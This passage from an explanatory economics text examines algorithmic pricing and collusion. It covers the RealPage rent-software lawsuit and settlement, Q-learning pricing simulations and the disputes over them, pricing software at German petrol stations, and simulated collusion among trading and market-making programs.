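Landlords could decline RealPage's recommendations and charge a different rent, which is an important point in the company's defence. GB eye's program, by contrast, changed prices automatically.

In reply, the Justice Department alleges that RealPage made its recommendations difficult and time-consuming to decline and encouraged landlords to accept them automatically, according to the American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026). The complaint also describes RealPage's pricing advisors as a "check and balance" on property managers. If these allegations are correct, a manager who wanted to cut the rent to fill empty flats had to do more work than one who followed the recommendation.

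Some features allegedly also limited price decreases or aligned prices between competing users. Even a modest limit on decreases can push rents up over time. Suppose a program can raise a rent by up to 5% a month but lower it by only 2%. If demand rises sharply one month and falls just as sharply the next, the rent is still about 3% higher than at the start.

The Justice Department also relies on statements by people in the industry. Fortune (2024) quotes from the complaint a RealPage executive who saw a "greater good in everybody succeeding" rather than competing in a way that holds the whole industry down. This is good evidence of how someone at RealPage saw the product, but weaker evidence about landlords, who may have bought the software just to get better forecasts.

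### Software that carries out an agreement and software that may replace one

Trod and GB eye did not need repricing software to reach an agreement. GB eye carried out its side by hand for the first few weeks, and both firms could have kept colluding without software, though with far more work. The emails prove that the agreement existed, and the code shows how the firms kept to it.

RealPage's software may have done what those emails did. The Justice Department does not need to show that the landlords ever wrote to each other about rents. According to a later department filing, the complaint alleges that RealPage and the six landlords unlawfully agreed to share and use competitively sensitive information. Each landlord's contract with RealPage is easy to prove, but it is harder to prove that the landlords had an understanding with each other, because each could have signed up without caring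 what the others did.

A landlord who gives confidential lease data to a company that also advises its rivals gives up something valuable. This makes more sense if the landlord expects to benefit from the rivals' data in return, so it is some evidence of a common understanding. There would be much less reason to infer one if the program used only advertised rents, even if all its users' rents rose together. Pricing programs may also keep prices high without a shared supplier. The European Eturas ruling and new statutes on pricing algorithms deal with other parts of the same problem.

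### Whether the software raised rents

Fortune reported that RealPage called the government's claims "devoid of merit". Rent-setting software can plausibly benefit tenants as well as landlords. A manager who sets rents by habit may leave flats empty in a weak market, while a program would cut the rent and fill them. In a strong market, the program would raise rents faster than the manager would, even without collusion. A rise in rents after landlords adopt the software therefore does not by itself show that they stopped competing.

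To separate the two effects, an economist would need to know which buildings used the software, what rents they charged and how many of their flats were empty. If the software only made each landlord better at pricing, rents should fall faster in weak markets and rise faster in strong ones. If it also weakened competition, areas where many competing buildings use it should have higher rents than local supply and demand would explain.

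### The settlement proposed in November 2025

On 24 November 2025 the Justice Department and RealPage announced a proposed settlement with no financial penalty or finding of wrongdoing, according to Baker McKenzie (2025). RealPage would stop using competitors' nonpublic data to generate current recommendations, and could train its models on that data only if it was at least a year old. Landlords would have to switch on automatic acceptance of recommendations themselves, according to CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent Software*.

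The terms listed by the U.S. Department of Justice also bar RealPage's models from estimating geographic effects for any area smaller than a state, which is broader than the rental markets in the complaint. RealPage must remove or redesign the features that limited price decreases or aligned competitors' prices. It must stop surveying landlords for sensitive information and stop discussing nonpublic trends or pricing strategies at its meetings on the software. It must also accept a court-appointed monitor and cooperate in the government's case against the property managers.

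A judge must approve the settlement after a public comment period, ProPublica noted. It was still awaiting approval in February 2026, when the American Antitrust Institute filed comments. The settlement does not end the lawsuits by state attorneys general or the class action in Tennessee, according to CRE Daily.

The terms would address one of the two mechanisms in the two-building example better than the other. Year-old leases would not reveal that a rival is about to charge $1,050. But if landlords raised their rents together a year ago, those leases could still lead a model to underestimate how many tenants a landlord would lose by raising the rent alone. The limit on geographic detail would make that error harder to learn for a particular city, but a model could still learn it for a whole state.

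## Pricing programs that learned to keep prices high: simulated duopolies and German petrol stations

The poster sellers told their programs whom not to undercut, and RealPage allegedly based its recommendations on data from competing landlords. Two pricing programs might still arrive at high prices without such instructions or data if each one learns what earns its owner the most. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this in a simulated market and found that prices settled well above the competitive level. Economists still disagree about why. There is also some evidence from German petrol stations, where profit margins rose after competing stations had apparently adopted pricing software.

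### How Q-learning works

The simulated programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each action in each situation. Suppose one of the two shopkeepers who can charge £9 or £10 uses such a program. The situation, s, is the pair of prices the shops charged last week, so the table has four rows. The action, a, is this week's price, so the table has two columns. Each entry, Q(s, a), estimates the shop's total earnings if it charges a now and the best price the program knows of in every later week. As before, a pound earned next week is worth δ pounds today.

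After each week, the program updates one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the week's profit, s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry in the row for s′. The learning rate, α, controls how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence.

Let δ be 0.95 and α be 0.15, and suppose both shops charged £10 last week. In that row, the program's estimates are £3,600 for charging £9 and £3,580 for charging £10. It therefore charges £9 while the rival stays at £10, and earns £300. The highest entry in the row for its new situation, in which it has just undercut the rival, is £3,200. The estimate for £9 becomes

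0.85 × £3,600 + 0.15 × (£300 + 0.95 × £3,200) = £3,561

The estimate has fallen even though £300 is the most the shop can earn in a week, because the program has learned from earlier weeks to put a low value on those that follow an undercut. The entry for £10 is now the higher of the two, so the program will charge £10 the next time it is in this situation. The program has no rule about retaliation or model of the rival.

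A program that always chose the highest entry would never test whether its other estimates were wrong. Q-learning programs therefore pick some prices at random, often at first and less over time. A single program in an unchanging environment will find the best policy if it explores enough. Two programs learning side by side have no such guarantee, because each keeps changing the other's environment.

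### The simulated market

Calvano and colleagues gave each of two firms a product that costs 1 to make. Buyers prefer the cheaper product but don't all switch to it, and some buy neither. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, firm 1 sells

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

and earns (p₁ − 1)q₁. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, rebuilt this market and give its two reference prices. The competitive price, at which neither firm could earn more in a single period by changing its own price, is 1.473. The price that maximises the firms' joint profit is 1.925. The following profits come from putting these prices into the formula.

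| Prices | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both charge 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Firm 1 charges 1.66, firm 2 charges 1.925 | 0.412 | 0.200 |

The firms therefore face the same dilemma as the two shops.

Each program could choose among 15 prices, equally spaced from just below the competitive price to just above the price that maximizes joint profit. Its memory covered only the two firms' prices from the previous period. That gave 225 possible situations and, with 15 prices for each, a table of 3,375 entries, one of which the program updated each period. It was set to maximize its own firm's profit, with a discount factor (δ) of 0.95. It started with no information about demand or the other firm, and the two programs could not communicate.

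The economists tried 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and the speed at which random exploration faded, and ran 1,000 sessions of each. A session ended when neither program had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 periods.

### How much of the extra profit the programs earned

To measure the result, the paper uses the share of the possible extra profit that the programs captured:

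Δ = (π − πN)/(πM − πN)

where π is a firm's average profit once prices have settled, πN its profit under competition and πM its profit at the joint-profit price. Averaged over the sessions for each setting, Δ was between 70% and 90%. It was about 85% at the setting that the economists studied most closely. By the formula above, that means a profit of about 0.32 per period, or 44% more than under competition.

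Adding firms reduced the gain but did not remove it. Three firms captured 64% of the extra profit and four captured 56%. Prices also stayed high when firms had unequal costs or when demand changed at random. The gain fell most when a firm entered and left the market at random. Δ then fell below 60%, and undercutting became profitable in a sizeable fraction of cases.

The programs priced almost competitively when, in theory, competitive pricing was the only stable outcome. With δ at 0.35, so that later profits counted for little, Δ fell to 16%. Δ was also small when the programs had no memory of past prices and so could not react to a price cut. This suggests that the high prices in the main experiment depend on memory and on valuing future profits, as tacit collusion does.

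### The forced price cut

Many economists reserve the term collusion for prices that firms sustain through a strategy of reward and punishment. Each firm keeps its price high as long as the others do, and if one cuts its price, the others respond in a way that leaves the firm that cut worse off. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) notes that most results on algorithmic pricing rest on equilibria of this type.

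Calvano and colleagues looked for such a strategy by waiting until a pair of programs had settled, then overriding one of them for a single period to make it cut its price. If both had been charging 1.78, the other program responded in the next period by cutting its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Both then raised their prices in steps, and in most cases they returned to their original prices within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the overridden program's discounted profits by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

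None of the programs punished a price cut forever. The economists attribute this to random exploration during training. One program would eventually have undercut the other by accident, and a permanent punishment would have trapped both at low prices.

After small forced cuts, both programs then went below the price of the original cut. Calvano and colleagues argue that a punishment would produce this further drop, but a system merely drifting back to its resting point would not. The argument is suggestive but not decisive. If most rows of the two tables happen to favor fairly low prices, any disturbance will send both prices down before they recover, whether or not the drop serves to deter anything.

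### Whether the programs learn too slowly to matter

At middling settings, the programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle. That is about eight years if a firm changes its price every five minutes, and more than 2,300 years if it changes its price daily. Few markets stay the same for eight years, and few owners would wait that long for a program to settle.

Calvano and colleagues acknowledged the problem and offered partial answers. Long before the programs settled, profits rose above what random experimentation alone would produce. Firms could also train their programs in a simulation before deploying them. But when the economists paired settled programs with new partners, Δ fell from 85% to about 20%, because each program had learned to coordinate with one particular rival. Δ then recovered most of that loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

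Even that recovery took tens of thousands of periods, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out, and the firms would be selling to real customers throughout. At one price change every five minutes, 50,000 periods would last nearly six months. Methods that update many entries at once should learn faster, but Calvano and colleagues left them to later work. Slow learning is less of an obstacle in financial markets, where a period can last a fraction of a second. Other economists have since tested Q-learning traders there.

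### How far the result depends on the settings

The economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes changed how pricing programs used each period's evidence. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that these programs ignored later profits, and that prices fell to the competitive level when each program updated its estimates for all prices, not just the one it had charged.

In the shop example, a program that charges £10 while its rival charges £9 earns nothing and lowers its estimate for £10. If it also calculates that £9 would have earned £150, it raises its estimate for £9 without having to try it. The program needs enough information about demand to do that calculation, so the method would not suit every firm.

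When these programs updated only their estimate for the price they had charged, prices stayed high, but perhaps for a different reason than in the 2020 study. *Algorithmic Collusion*, a reply by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, distinguishes programs that explore at random from those that explore mechanically. A mechanical program might start with estimates that are far too high and try each price in turn until the estimates come down. The reply argues that programs exploring at random learn genuinely collusive strategies.

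The number of available prices also matters. Calvano and colleagues report that Δ was still 70% with a grid of 100 prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found a much steeper decline. With 15 prices, their programs raised prices 64% of the way from the competitive level to the joint-profit one, but with 100 prices, only 24%. In the market described above, a price 24% of the way up gives a firm about 37% of the extra profit, well below the 70% that Calvano and colleagues found. One likely reason for the disagreement is that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped training after two million periods, while Calvano and colleagues let their programs run until they settled. Real firms can choose among far more than 15 prices, so the lower result may be more relevant.

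Real firms also choose their own software settings, and they could choose ones that compete harder. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, Conjeaud (2023) models two players who each choose how much their Q-learning program explores. In every equilibrium of the model, both earn more than they would under competition. In the simulations, the players tended to choose more exploration than was good for their joint profits, so letting them choose weakened the collusion but did not end it.

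### Whether the programs punish or just fail to look

A more basic objection is that the programs may keep prices high by mistake. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports that Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin attribute the seemingly collusive results to imperfect exploration rather than to sophisticated algorithms. On this view, each program could earn more by undercutting its rival but hasn't explored well enough to learn this. Economists call this spurious collusion, as opposed to genuine collusion, in which a reward-and-punishment strategy keeps prices high.

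Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tried to separate the two. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the rebuilt market, switched off learning, and examined the finished tables. Their programs behaved much like the originals. Prices ended up two-thirds of the way from the competitive level to the level that maximizes joint profit, which gave the programs about 86% of the extra profit available from joint pricing. When one program was forced to cut its price for one period, its rival also cut its price in nearly every pair, and the forced cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

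They then forced one program to raise its price to 1.925. In 960 pairs, the rival responded by cutting its own price, on average from about 1.78 to 1.51, and both then returned to their earlier prices. Epivent and Lambin had already found that increases set off the same price wars as cuts. This is odd behaviour for a cartel member, whose partner has just moved towards the price that is best for both. It does not rule out punishment, though, because a strategy that reacts to every price change also reacts to cuts, as the two researchers accept.

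The structure of the tables could explain the return to high prices more simply. Once learning stops, each of the 225 possible price pairs leads to exactly one next pair. In 914 of the 1,024 cases, all 225 eventually led to the same final price or repeating cycle, so prices would recover from any disturbance, whatever its cause. Calvano and colleagues had noticed the same property in 92% of their sessions and interpreted it as the programs resuming cooperation. Pairs of tables filled with random numbers also returned to their starting point in 70% of trials, although they took nearly three times as long as trained pairs.

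The most important test was whether undercutting is profitable. For each program, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso held the rival's table fixed and calculated the most profitable plan against it. On average, that plan earned 17.5% more than the program's own behaviour, and in all but one pair at least one program could have gained. A program that cuts its price once and then returns to its usual table loses money, but one that keeps choosing its best price at every step, based on how the rival's table will respond, usually makes money.

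That is hard to reconcile with the 2020 paper's claim that even a very clever opponent could gain little by exploiting the trained programs. In about half of that paper's main sessions, neither program could gain by deviating from the prices it had settled on, and the average loss from not deviating was 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this check covered only a single change of price followed by a return to the old behaviour. When they trained five pairs of programs until the programs settled by the original rule, the available gain fell from 17.5% to 10.4%. This suggests that part of the 17.5% came from stopping the training early, though five pairs is a small sample.

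The rival's reaction therefore deters the simplest kind of undercutting, but it would not deter a competitor who studied the program and planned several moves ahead. The calculation with fixed tables leaves out that such a competitor would face a rival that continues to learn. Because the optimiser's search was incomplete, the programs in these simulations settled on high prices and never reached the more profitable undercutting that might have lowered prices for buyers.

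### High prices without any punishment

Prices can also rise when the programs cannot punish a rival. Hansen, Misra and Pai found prices above the competitive level using programs that only keep a running estimate of what each price earns and store nothing about the rival's behaviour. These estimates can be misleading if the programs' price experiments happen to coincide.

Suppose the two shops' programs experiment independently, each charging £9 half the time and £10 the rest. Charging £10 earns £200 when the rival also charges £10 and nothing when it charges £9, an average of £100. Charging £9 earns £300 when the rival charges £10 and £150 when it charges £9, an average of £225, so both programs learn to charge £9. Now suppose the programs happen to charge the same price as each other every week. Each records £200 for £10 and £150 for £9, so both learn to charge £10. Banchio and Mantegazza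 describe a related process they call spontaneous coupling, in which correlated errors in the programs' estimates keep prices high.

A program can keep prices high without learning. If firm 2 in the simulated market uses software that instantly matches firm 1's price, firm 1 cannot win customers by undercutting. Both firms will always charge the same price, so firm 1 profits most by charging 1.925. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) found that some online retailers use technology that responds automatically to rivals' prices. In their model, simple pricing algorithms can raise prices even in a competitive equilibrium.

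*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes Abada and co-authors' argument that the harm to consumers comes from the prices, not from the rules or learning methods that produce them. The paper treats collusion as a narrower case of anti-competitive algorithmic pricing, where several firms' behaviour jointly sustains the high prices. The simulations are strong evidence that profit-seeking programs can reach prices above the competitive level without instructions to do so, but weaker evidence of tacit collusion, which requires each program to be deterred from undercutting by the other's expected reaction.

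### How economists identified pricing software at German petrol stations

Studying a real market avoids the simulations' artificial demand and 15-price grids, but outsiders can rarely see which pricing programs firms use. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) therefore had to infer from German petrol stations' behaviour which ones had adopted pricing software. The stations must report every price change immediately to a public authority, and the economists had data on every station in the country from 2016 to 2018. Trade publications suggested that AI-based pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017.

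Two members of the team, Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, explain the method. The economists tracked four features of each station's pricing that such software should alter:

- the number of price changes a day
- the speed of its response to competitors' price changes
- its response to changes in the price of crude oil
- its response to local weather

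For each feature, the economists looked for a structural break, meaning a week after which the station behaved differently. If a station changed its price about four times a day until July 2017 and about nine times a day afterwards, an average for each period would fit the data much better than a single average. They tried every possible week as the break and chose the one that improved the fit most.

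A new manager could change one feature of a station's pricing, so a station counted as an adopter only if at least two features had breaks within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test. Some may have met it by chance, but the best reason to trust the classification is that most of the breaks were in the summer of 2017, when the software was becoming available.

### Separating the software from other causes

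Stations that adopt pricing software may differ from those that don't. If a new housing estate brings a station more customers, its manager may both buy software and raise prices, and anyone who simply compared stations with and without software would wrongly attribute the increase to the software.

Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by the station's brand as an instrument, a factor that makes the station's own adoption more likely but should not otherwise affect its margin. Brands such as Shell have helped their stations install other technologies, such as electronic payment, and a brand's national decision should not depend on one station's new neighbours. Since nobody outside the brands could observe that decision either, the economists used the share of the brand's stations that had adopted as a proxy.

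The instrument fails if a brand changed something else when it adopted pricing software. Its head office might also have told stations to aim for higher margins, and the estimate would then mix the two effects. In the working-paper version of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) also tried local broadband quality as an instrument, because most of the software needs a fast connection. The estimates were similar, though somewhat larger. Broadband quality is unlikely to depend on a brand's pricing policy, so this reduces that particular concern.

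### What happened to margins

Clark and Ershov report that adoption raised a station's margin by about 15% on average. (The margin is the amount by which the retail price exceeds the wholesale price.) The average conceals large differences between local markets:

| Stations in the local market | Which of them adopted | Effect on margins |
|---|---|---|
| One | The only station | No increase |
| Two or three | Some but not all | No increase |
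| Two or three | All | Almost 40% higher |

Accounts differ on the last figure. MSI (2024), a marketing research institute that hosted a talk by Ershov, gives it as 30%. In the 2021 working paper, which made this comparison only for two-station markets, the increase was 38%, or 3.2 cents a litre. That would add €1.60 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

The working paper found higher margins only where every competitor had adopted the software, as one would expect if the software weakened competition. When stations with no competitors adopted it, their average margins did not change significantly and their highest prices fell. Those stations should have benefited too if the software only predicted demand better. Margins also did not change when only one of two competitors adopted, so the software does not seem to have raised prices just by improving one station's pricing. The definition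 of a local market is rough, though, because the paper treated a station as a monopolist if it had no competitor in its postcode, even if there was one just over the boundary.

In markets where all stations had adopted pricing algorithms, a station also became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow an increase. Clark and Ershov compare this to a punishment strategy or a policy of matching prices. The simulated programs cut their prices after increases as well, so the stations' behaviour looks more like deliberate deterrence than theirs. But a station that quickly matches a cut may only be trying to keep its customers.

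### The year's delay

According to the working paper, margins did not start to rise until about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted pricing software. Assad and colleagues took this as a sign that the programs had needed time to learn tacitly collusive strategies, as the simulated ones had. If the software had come with a rule for keeping prices high, margins should have risen much sooner.

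The comparison with the simulations is loose. A station that changed its price 20 times a day would make only 7,300 changes in a year, less than a hundredth of the 850,000 periods that the Q-learning programs took to learn. If learning was the cause, the German software must have learned much faster. Its developers describe training it on past data before use. There are other possible explanations. For example, managers may have overruled the software at first and come to trust it later. Most adopters started using the software in mid-2017 and the data end in December 2018, so the economists saw only about six months of higher margins in most of these markets.

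### What nobody saw inside the software

Assad and colleagues never saw the programs' code. Suppliers say in promotional material that the software uses AI to maximise profits, takes competitors' prices into account, and runs without human intervention at most of the firms that use it. Clark and Ershov infer that many of these programs use reinforcement learning, but the promotional material does not reveal how a program calculates its objective, how far ahead it looks, or whether someone gave it a rule against undercutting.

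The economists also could not tell whether competing stations had bought the same program. If the stations had, a common supplier might have pooled their data or built in the same response to price cuts, and the case would resemble the allegations against RealPage more than Calvano's independent learners. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities carry out a census of petrol-pricing software to settle this. They say they know of no direct evidence of anti-competitive behaviour by any of the software firms or petrol brands involved.

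## Simulated trading programs that learned to restrain competition

The leading studies of learned collusion between trading programs rely on theory and simulation, unlike the research on German petrol stations, which used real prices. The best known, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), simulates a market in which Q-learning programs trade on private information. The programs competed less than independent rivals would in theory. In some markets this was because they punished each other for trading too much, and in others because they all made the same learning mistake.

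### Why informed traders gain by holding back

The study extends a standard model that the economist Kyle published in 1985. In each period, people trade an asset that pays out and expires at the end of the period, such as an option in its last hours. The market has four kinds of participants:

- Speculators, such as hedge funds, know exactly what the asset will pay.
- Noise traders buy or sell random amounts for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash.
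- Information-insensitive investors know only what such assets pay on average, and buy more the further the price falls below that.
- A market maker sees the combined orders of speculators and noise traders, but not who sent which. It sets the price and takes the other side of whatever is left over.

The market maker wants to hold few leftover units and to set a price close to the asset's value. Formally, it minimises the expected value of

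(y + z)² + θ(p − v)²

where y is the combined order from speculators and noise traders, z is the demand from information-insensitive investors, p is the price, v is what the asset will pay, and θ is the weight on accuracy. The resulting price is v̄ + λy, where v̄ is the average payout and λ measures how strongly orders move the price.

Suppose the average payout is £100, every 1,000 units of net buying raises the price by £1, and two speculators learn that this asset will pay £112. Leaving out noise traders, their profits depend on how much they buy:

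| A buys | B buys | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4,000 | £108.00 | £16,000 | £16,000 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | £106.00 | £18,000 | £18,000 |
| 4,500 | 3,000 | £107.50 | £20,250 | £13,500 |

The top row shows the competitive outcome, in which neither speculator can gain by changing only her own order. A cartel would choose the second row, because buying less keeps the price low and both earn more on each unit. But if B buys only 3,000, A earns the most by buying 4,500, which reduces B's profit. The speculators therefore face the same dilemma as the two shops, except that they restrain their orders rather than their price cuts.

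### Retaliation triggered by the price

Neither speculator can see the other's order, but once the asset has paid out, each can compare the payout with the price. If both bought 3,000 units of an asset worth £112, the price should have been about £106. A price of £107.50 suggests someone bought too much.

A price-trigger strategy uses this clue. Each speculator holds back until the price passes a threshold, then trades competitively for a few periods before holding back again. The threat of losing the profits from holding back deters both speculators from placing large orders.

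Noise traders make the clue less reliable. An unexplained £1.50 move stands out if their orders typically move the price by 20p, but if they typically move it by £5, the speculators can't tell whether a rival's large order or chance was responsible. Dou and colleagues proved that price-trigger collusion is impossible in their model when there is too much noise.

They proved that collusion that depends on spotting oversized orders is also impossible when there are too few information-insensitive investors. The market maker then concentrates on setting an accurate price, so speculators have to hide their orders among those of the noise traders. When there is less noise trading, speculators trade less too, so an oversized order is no easier to spot.

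### Learning errors that all the programs share

Programs can also end up holding back without any threat of retaliation. Suppose noise traders buy or sell 10,000 units at random, moving the price by £10 either way, and B buys 3,000. A's profit is then:

| A buys | Noise traders buy | Noise traders sell | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | −£12,000 | £48,000 | £18,000 |
| 4,500 | −£24,750 | £65,250 | £20,250 |

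The larger order is better on average, but its results vary more. After a run of bad luck with large orders, a Q-learning program lowers its estimate of their value and switches to smaller ones. It then rarely tries a large order again, so the estimate stays too low. After a run of good luck, the program keeps placing large orders, and later results bring the estimate back down. So only underestimates persist, and they affect large orders most.

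Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning. Each program could earn more by trading more, but because all of them no longer place large orders, they all earn the higher profits of a cartel. The economists call this outcome "artificial stupidity" and the price-trigger one "artificial intelligence". In a March 2025 version of the paper, they report that programs that forget old results faster make larger errors of this kind and earn more as a group.

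### What the simulated programs earned

The main simulations had two speculators, each run by a separate Q-learning program that maximised its own trading profit. A pound of profit next period was treated as worth 95p today. Each period, a program observed the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price, then chose one of 15 order sizes. On the paper's grid, each program's table held 46,500 estimates. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions, and a session ended once neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods.

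The programs earned more than competitive profits at every level of noise, but how they did so depended on the market:

| Information-insensitive investors | Noise | What kept profits high |
|---|---|---|
| Many | Low | Price triggers |
| Many | High | Learning errors |
| Few | Low or high | Learning errors |

With many information-insensitive investors and little noise, the programs captured about 75% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. This was only about 10% more than they would have earned by competing, because even a perfect cartel of two gains just 12.5% in this model (£18,000 rather than £16,000). In the example, speculators who captured 75% of the extra profit would each buy 3,500 units at £107 and earn £17,500.

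Larger cartels have more to gain. By the same formulas, three speculators could raise their profits by a third by colluding, and ten could triple theirs. But Dou and colleagues found that the programs captured a smaller share of the possible gain as their number grew.

As noise increased from a low level, the programs' extra profit fell because prices became less useful for detecting large orders. It rose again in very noisy markets as the learning errors grew. Judging by the model's parameters, random orders in the low-noise market were typically about a thousandth the size of a speculator's. Real markets are probably far noisier, so learning errors may be the more realistic of the two explanations.

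### Evidence that the programs used price triggers

To check whether programs in the low-noise market were retaliating, Dou and colleagues waited until the programs had settled, then added an unexpected noise order that moved the price against them. An order 0.25% the size of a speculator's usual one did not, on average, change how the programs traded next. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all made both programs trade more aggressively in the following period, by about the same amount, and slightly more aggressively in the period after that. A price-trigger strategy would produce this pattern, since it depends on whether the price passes a threshold and not on how far.

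The paper compares these responses with those of an ideal price-trigger strategy, and they look very similar. But the economists had chosen the strategy's threshold and the length and likelihood of its retaliation to match the programs, so some of the similarity was guaranteed. In a second, more convincing experiment, they stopped the programs from observing the previous price, and the extra profit fell to zero.

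It is less clear whether retaliation would deter a more capable rival. Dou and colleagues found that neither program would have gained from a small change of strategy, though they acknowledge that the outcome does not fully meet the theoretical standard for stability. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated that a rival who planned several moves ahead could exploit the simulated pricing programs, and the same calculation would be a good test of these trading programs.

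### Who pays for the extra profit

According to Dou and colleagues, programs that used price triggers profited mainly at the expense of information-insensitive investors, while those that relied on learning errors profited mainly at the expense of noise traders. These two groups could include pension funds that buy options as protection and investors who need to sell in a hurry.

People who rely on market prices are also worse off. In the example, competing speculators move the price from £100 to £108, two-thirds of the way to the true value of £112. When each buys 3,500 units instead of 4,000, the price reaches only £107, so the error grows from £4 to £5. The paper measures how informative prices are by the variance of the speculators' orders relative to that of the noise traders' orders. By that measure, the smaller orders make prices about 23% less informative.

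In the simulations, prices were less informative, pricing errors were larger and liquidity was lower when the programs colluded more, regardless of how they had come to collude. The paper counts a market as less liquid when a given noise order forces the market maker to take on a larger position.

### Whether restraint without agreement is collusion

Fortune (2025) described the programs as forming "price-fixing cartels". The columnist Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to such language. He counted 322 uses of "collusion" or its variants in the Wharton paper's 44 pages, although its abstract says that the programs had no agreement, communication or intent. To Brown, collusion means a secret agreement, with a suggestion of wrongdoing.

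Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour. Under their definition, traders collude if together they earn more than competitive profits while each could make a short-term gain by deviating at the others' expense. They acknowledge that this differs from legal definitions, which emphasise intent. They worry that enforcement aimed at communication and shared intent will miss programs that do the same harm without either.

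Brown is right that holding back is normal. A lone speculator with private information would limit her order to avoid driving up the price, and even the competing speculators in the example stop at 4,000 units each. But the study counts only restraint beyond that level, which lowers liquidity and makes prices less accurate whatever it is called.

His objection applies more strongly to the learning errors. A program that avoids large orders merely because it underestimates their value isn't deterred by how it expects its rivals to react, as it would be in tacit collusion. Dou and colleagues concede that Calvano and co-authors might not count this as collusion. The low-noise results come much closer to tacit collusion, because the extra profit disappeared when the programs could no longer react to past prices.

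### Whether real programs would have time to learn this

Hao Yang, a finance researcher at USI Lugano, discussed the study at a workshop in early 2025. In slides also titled *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Yang (2025) asked whether trading firms train programs for so long, whether they have enough data to do it, and what happens when market conditions change between episodes. He also asked whether programs that behave as economic theory predicts have actually learned its principles.

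The training time is a serious problem. The programs needed between about 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. Trading thousands of times a second, as high-frequency firms can, wouldn't shorten the training, because a program in this model can't calculate its profit until the asset has paid out. If a new contract expired every minute, day and night, 20 million periods would take 38 years.

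Dou and colleagues reply that training in live markets is impractical, and that hedge funds often train such programs in simulated markets before using them. Simulation would solve the problem of time, but a firm can only simulate its rivals by guessing how they trade. When Calvano and co-authors paired trained pricing programs with new partners, most of the extra profit disappeared at first. Price triggers might fail too if two firms' programs had learned different thresholds. The learning errors should carry over better, since a program that has mistakenly learned to avoid large orders will do so whoever it trades against.

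But the errors are profitable only while competitors make them too. All the programs in the main simulations used the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues say this helps collusion but isn't necessary for it. A firm with a better program could place the large orders that its rivals avoid. When the economists let the programs choose how quickly to forget old results, the programs often settled on less accurate learning, even though any one of them could have gained by switching to a better version on its own. Real firms employ people to look for such advantages, so this result may not apply to them.

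Yang also saw good news in the study, because policies based on economic theory remain largely valid if the programs behave much as that theory predicts. In March 2025, the economists described their work as qualitative and "intended as a proof-of-concept demonstration". The *American Economic Review* had invited Dou and colleagues to revise and resubmit the paper by the time they issued it as a working paper that July.

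### Market-making programs and the size of a tick

Market makers can also restrain competition by keeping a wide gap between the prices at which they offer to buy and to sell. Competition should narrow this gap, called the spread, but not to zero, because some customers know more than the market maker does. Suppose a share is worth either £9 or £11, with equal probability, and a quarter of customers know which. If a customer wants to buy, the share is more likely to be worth £11. To break even, a market maker has to sell at £10.25 and buy at £9.75, so only a spread wider than 50p would suggest weak competition.

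Jean-Edouard Colliard, Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo had Q-learning programs compete as market makers in a setting like this. According to Yang's summary, the programs did not undercut each other. Dou and colleagues point out that the programs had no memory of earlier periods, so they could not have been punishing each other for past quotes. Yang takes the result as further evidence that Q-learning favours safe choices over risky ones with higher average returns.

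Memory therefore seems to matter less when outcomes are random. Without memory, Calvano's pricing programs earned little extra profit in a predictable market, and the low-noise trading programs earned none. A market maker's profit from a quote depends heavily on whether the next customer happens to be well informed, so a program has many chances to underestimate how profitable a competitive quote is. This explanation fits all three findings, but testing it would require running the same program with different amounts of randomness.

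Álvaro Cartea and co-authors have also studied market-making programs without memory. These programs use multi-armed bandit algorithms, which only estimate how well each action pays. In separate work, they proved that Q-learning can settle on collusive outcomes in much simpler games, typically with two players who each have two choices.

The tick size can keep spreads wide even if nobody learns or colludes. Suppose a share is worth £10, all customers are uninformed, and two market makers split the customers when they quote the same selling price. With a 1p tick, if both sell at £10.05, each earns an average of 2.5p per customer. Undercutting to £10.04 wins every customer and earns 4p. Undercutting stops raising profit at £10.02, where a market maker earns 1p per customer whether it matches its rival or undercuts. With a 5p tick, this happens at £10.10.

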